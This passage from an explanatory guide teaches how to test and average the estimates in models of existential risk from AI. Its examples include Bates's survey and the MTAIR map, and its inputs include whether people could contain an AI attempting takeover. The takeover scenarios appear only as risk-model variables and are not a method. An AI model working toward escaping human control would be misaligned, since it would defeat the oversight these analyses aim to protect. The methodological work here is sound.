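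The analyst also has to decide what "keeping the others fixed" means. If safety research is less productive than expected, past research probably achieved less too, so a launch today may carry a risk above 40%. Gan varies the productivity of safety research in two ways. The first keeps the danger of each model before any safety work the same, so weaker research raises the risk of development at full speed. The second rescales that danger so that full speed always carries a 75% risk, which suits someone who is confident about the overall risk but not about how research affects it.

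### Changing several inputs together

The 39% break-even for collapse looks reassuring, but it depends on another assumption. In the example, a slowdown that collapses leads to a launch no more dangerous than a launch today, so trying a slowdown costs almost nothing. The table shows the slowdown's chance of survival when both assumptions can change:

| Yearly hazard of collapse | Launch after a collapse carries 40% risk | Every collapse is fatal |
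|---|---|---|
| 3% | 82% | 67% |
| 6% | 76% | 49% |

Either change alone leaves the slowdown ahead of launching now, at 60%, but both together put it well behind. If every collapse is fatal, the slowdown falls behind launching now once the yearly hazard of collapse passes about 4%, instead of 39%. If a launch after a collapse carries a 60% risk, that threshold is about 9%.

An analyst who tested the inputs separately would miss this reversal. The two changes could easily occur together, because hostility between governments could make a slowdown more likely to collapse and could also make the launch that follows more reckless. Two changes interact similarly in Gan's calculations on when to pause. Each barely moved the best date on its own, but together they moved it by nine months.

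Testing every combination of input values soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs with three values each give 59,049. Almost any ranking will reverse under some of these combinations. A reversal matters only if the combination behind it is plausible, so the analyst should describe a world that would produce those values.

### Changing the structure

A *structural assumption* concerns the form of the model, such as which events can happen and in what order. No range of input values will reveal what happens if the form is wrong. Changing one structural assumption at a time in the example gives these chances of survival:

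| Change | Launch now | Slowdown | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 82% | 37% |
| Every collapse is fatal | 60% | 67% | 37% |
| The horizon is 100 years | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| A yearly risk of 0.05% remains after launch | 36% | 50% | 37% |
| Background hazard halves every century | 60% | 82% | 87% |

Launching now never ranks first. Whether the slowdown or the halt does depends on the time horizon and on whether the background hazard falls over time, which is the issue behind the finite-hazard condition. With some risk remaining after launch, the slowdown still ranks first, but the halt moves slightly ahead of launching now. The halt would also rank above the slowdown if the remaining risk exceeded about 0.08% a year.

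Structural assumptions can have break-even values too. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether the background hazard stays constant or halves every century. The halt has the higher average chance of survival only if the analyst is more than 91% confident that the hazard halves.

These tests all compare the same three strategies, but a better one may be missing. A 30-year halt followed by a launch would give a 97% chance of survival if safety work continued at 15% a year. It does far better than the permanent halt because the delay removes most of the launch risk and the launch then ends the background hazard. An analysis limited to the original three strategies would make the ten-year slowdown look like the best choice.

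A model that chains fixed probabilities together also leaves out time, so it cannot account for researchers solving alignment before a dangerous system takes over. Suppose the model gives a 10% risk of disaster, assuming no solution comes in time. If the disaster would take 20 years on average and the solution 40, and both occur at constant rates, the solution has a one-in-three chance of coming first, which lowers the risk to 6.7%.

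There is some evidence that people disagree more about structure than about plain facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the premises behind opinions on existential risk from AI, using 7,477 pairs. Beliefs about what causes what made up 29% of the premises but 37% of the points of disagreement. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 25% of the points of disagreement, while factual claims made up 39% and 19%. If this pattern holds generally, refining the inputs of one model will not settle many arguments, because the other side would have built a different model.

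A structural test is also useful when the result changes only slightly or not at all. If half the danger comes from having a powerful model and half from building a stronger one, Gan's cautious policy needs safety research to be 21% more productive than the minimum any policy would need. If all the danger comes from having the model, the gap shrinks to about 3%. Both versions support learning first and developing later.

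### Simulation over ranges

Break-even values show where a ranking changes, but not how likely the inputs are to reach those values. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for that likelihood. The analyst gives each input a range and states how probable each part of the range is. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates survival under every strategy using those same values, and repeats this thousands of times.

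With only one uncertain input, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the background hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% a year, which averages 0.1%. The halt then gives a 90% chance of survival in the first case and 15% in the second, or 53% on average. Using the average hazard instead would give 37%. The slowdown's average stays close to 82% because the background hazard applies for only ten years.

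The share of runs that a strategy wins is a poor guide to which strategy is best. If the lower hazard has a 60% chance of being right, the halt beats the slowdown in 60% of runs. But humanity's average chance of survival is 60% under the halt, well below the 82% under the slowdown, because the halt wins by only a few points and loses by far more.

Running a simulation more times makes the calculation more precise but doesn't improve the evidence behind it. If someone guessed the range for an input, the result still depends on that guess, even after a million draws. Simulations also usually draw each input independently unless the analyst specifies otherwise, which leaves out causes that affect several inputs at once.

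### How uncertainty can make a risk look smaller

Suppose four safeguards must all fail for a catastrophe to occur. Each has a failure chance of either 10% or 90%, independently and with equal odds, so there are sixteen equally likely worlds:

| Safeguards with a 90% failure chance | Number of worlds | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
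| Three | 4 | 7.29% |
| Four | 1 | 65.61% |

The mean risk is 6.25%, the same as if every safeguard had a 50% chance of failing. The median is only 0.81%, because one reliable safeguard makes the risk fairly small and two make it very small. Eleven of the sixteen worlds have a risk below 1%. The worst world contributes about two-thirds of the mean.

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also published under the pseudonym Froolow, applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's chain. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums about the probability of each step, given that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent.

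The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of these forecasts and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The simple mean was 9.65%, but Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gave the essay's headline figure of 1.6%. This method converts each probability into odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. For probabilities of 1% and 50%, it gives 9.1%, whereas the simple mean is 25.5%. For the sixteen worlds above, it gives 0.88%.

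Part of the fall from 18.7% comes from a change in how the answers were averaged rather than from the simulation, because if the draws are independent, the mean of the products must equal the product of the means. The 18.7% is higher than 9.65% because Bates had averaged the answers to each question by their odds, which in this survey gave higher figures than simple averages would have.

The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the risk at 15% and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. Bates argued that funders should plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and should spend far more on finding out which we live in. The most informative step in the chain was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. If their chance of containing it was about 60% or higher, the world was very probably a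 low-risk one.

Bates's method depends heavily on the assumption that the answers are independent. One reader of the essay illustrated this with two forecasters, one of whom gives each of six steps a 10% chance and the other 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random to create artificial forecasts gives a mean of only 2.6%, because nearly every forecast includes some of the 10% answers. But the two forecasters probably disagree about every step for the same underlying reason, in which case their answers are not independent.

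Bates tested how mixing different respondents' answers had affected the survey result by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead. The simple mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, so mixing had removed almost half of the mean risk. The geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

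### Which average should guide a decision

Several readers objected that 1.6% could not be the overall risk. Bates's own results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk. If the artificial forecasts represent worlds that humanity might be in, the overall risk must be the simple mean of the risks in those forecasts.

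*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reaches the same conclusion. It comes from MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risk), a project that maps the assumptions behind debates about AI. The article starts with Carlsmith's own probabilities, which give a 5% risk, and spreads each one over a wider and wider range. The median risk falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

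E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of x tend to go with high values of y. With independent inputs the covariance is zero, so adding uncertainty leaves the mean of the product unchanged as long as the mean of each input stays the same. With positive covariance, the mean risk rises.

Bates had borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why astronomers see no sign of aliens. According to the MTAIR article, the effect is real in that paper because it estimates the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilisation we could detect. That probability depends on how often the calculation gives a number below one, and greater uncertainty makes such low results more common. The probability of a catastrophe, however, depends on the mean, which greater uncertainty does not reduce.

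The article also shows that a different model reverses the effect. Suppose humanity must meet four requirements to survive, and has either a 10% or a 90% chance of meeting each one. The mean risk is 93.75%, the same as if each chance were 50%, but the median is 99.19%, so uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous. This model differs from the first in more than wording, because any one failure is now enough for a catastrophe. An analyst who reports only medians is likely to get a reassuring answer from one model and a frightening answer from the other.

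Bates had a weak preference for the geometric mean but cared more about the full spread of results. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine several people's opinions about the same probability, because a simple mean treats 99% and 99.99% as almost the same answer, although the second expresses far more confidence. One reader also cited two large comparisons of forecasts in which the geometric mean of the odds had done better than the simple mean. But after combining the opinions, the analyst still needs a simple mean to account for any remaining uncertainty about which world is real.

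Relying on the median rather than the mean can change a decision. Suppose a precaution would remove all the risk in the sixteen worlds above but carry its own 2% risk of catastrophe. A government that relied on the median of 0.81% would reject the precaution and face an average risk of 6.25%, while one that relied on the mean would accept it and face 2%. If the government could first find out which world it was in, it would take the precaution only in the five most dangerous worlds, and the average risk would fall to 0.95%. Bates is right that learning which world is real could be very valuable, even though 1.6% is the wrong figure to act on until then.

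The mean depends mostly on the worst worlds, where there is often the least evidence. If a few respondents gave very high answers because they misunderstood a question, their mistakes could dominate the result. An analyst should report how much of the mean comes from the most extreme tenth of cases and explain why those cases are credible.

### What a map of assumptions adds

Simulation explores one model, which a reader may reject. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) presents an early version of a map that shows how the main disagreements about AI risk depend on one another. According to the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the map extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and draws on published research and discussions with experts. The map's software can also take probability estimates.

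Readers can use the map to trace a disagreement to its source. For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. The answer affects how likely the AI is to modify itself or design its successors, which affects how fast its abilities could grow, and so how likely a catastrophe is. Two people who give different probabilities of catastrophe may find that their disagreement starts with this first question. Someone who changes their mind about it can also use the map's links, which a list of separate inputs would leave out, to see which other estimates to revise.

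The arrows on the map show where information about one thing should change beliefs about another, which doesn't always mean that the first causes the second. A policy analyst who takes an arrow from "governments cooperate" to "catastrophe is less likely" to mean that cooperation reduces the risk may therefore be wrong, because a third factor could affect both.

Barrett and Baum combined their fault tree with influence diagrams, which avoid some of this confusion by marking the things that somebody can decide. The diagrams also show that a measure can affect the risk in more than one place. Enhancing human abilities, for instance, might help people keep up with AI, but enhanced people might also build an unsafe AI. An analysis that included only the first effect would make the measure look too good.

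MTAIR's article quantifies a small part of this problem. It uses Carlsmith's chain as its only detailed model and lets users combine it with "outside view" arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster. If the chain gives a 5% risk and the outside arguments suggest 1%, giving the chain three times as much weight produces a combined risk of 4%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would produce 3%. Weighting allows for the possibility that the whole chain is misguided, but the weights are guesses too.

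The workshop also revealed problems that changing the numbers would not fix. Some participants imagined peaceful takeovers that could happen without Carlsmith's trillion-dollar premise being true. His third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, could be true even if careful developers already had safe systems to defend against dangerous ones, so anyone estimating the later steps would have to average over worlds with and without such defences. Participants suggested splitting this premise into separate questions about how likely developers are to build dangerous systems and how hard it is to build safe ones.

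In arguing for explicit models, the article cites a decades-long conflict over what to do with old oil platforms off the coast of California. A shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan, which is encouraging evidence that a model can focus a dispute on particular assumptions. However, the parties in California could study real platforms, while people arguing about superintelligence have much less to measure. A model may help them identify where they disagree without bringing them closer to agreement.

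### A checklist for published analyses

A reader can find many faults without rebuilding the model. The faults near the top of this list can make the whole comparison meaningless, so they are worth checking for first.

| Fault | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Survival is vague | Look for a definition, an end date and a list of the dangers that count. A halt will look almost perfect if only deaths caused by AI count. |
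| The goal changes without notice | See whether the ranking is by survival of the species, the interests of people now alive or economic welfare. |
| One strategy gets its best case | Check whether the figure for a treaty includes the chance that it fails, and what happens then. |
| An obvious strategy is missing | Look for options between the extremes, such as a long halt followed by a launch. |
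| Later steps ignore earlier ones | Ask whether each probability assumes that everything before it in the chain has happened. |
| Safeguards fail independently | Look for a fact that could defeat several at once, such as alignment being harder than expected. |
| The list runs in only one direction | Try listing ways to survive if the author lists ways to die, or the reverse, and compare the totals. |
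| A forecast stands in for an effect | Check whether the author compares worlds that adopt a plan with worlds that don't, without allowing for other differences between them. |
| Rivals never react | Ask what a competitor would do if the strategy worked, and if it failed. |
| Risk stops or continues without a reason | Look for an argument about the hazard after launch, and about the hazard if nobody launches. |
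| A borrowed number has changed its meaning | Find the original and compare the event, the date and the conditions. |
| An assumption returns as a result | See whether the author chose an input to reproduce somebody else's guess. |
| The average is the wrong one | Look for the mean risk as well as the median, and for how much of it comes from extreme cases. |
| The tests are too gentle | Look for break-even values, inputs that change together and at least one different model. |
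| The arithmetic is wrong | Recalculate one result from the stated inputs. |
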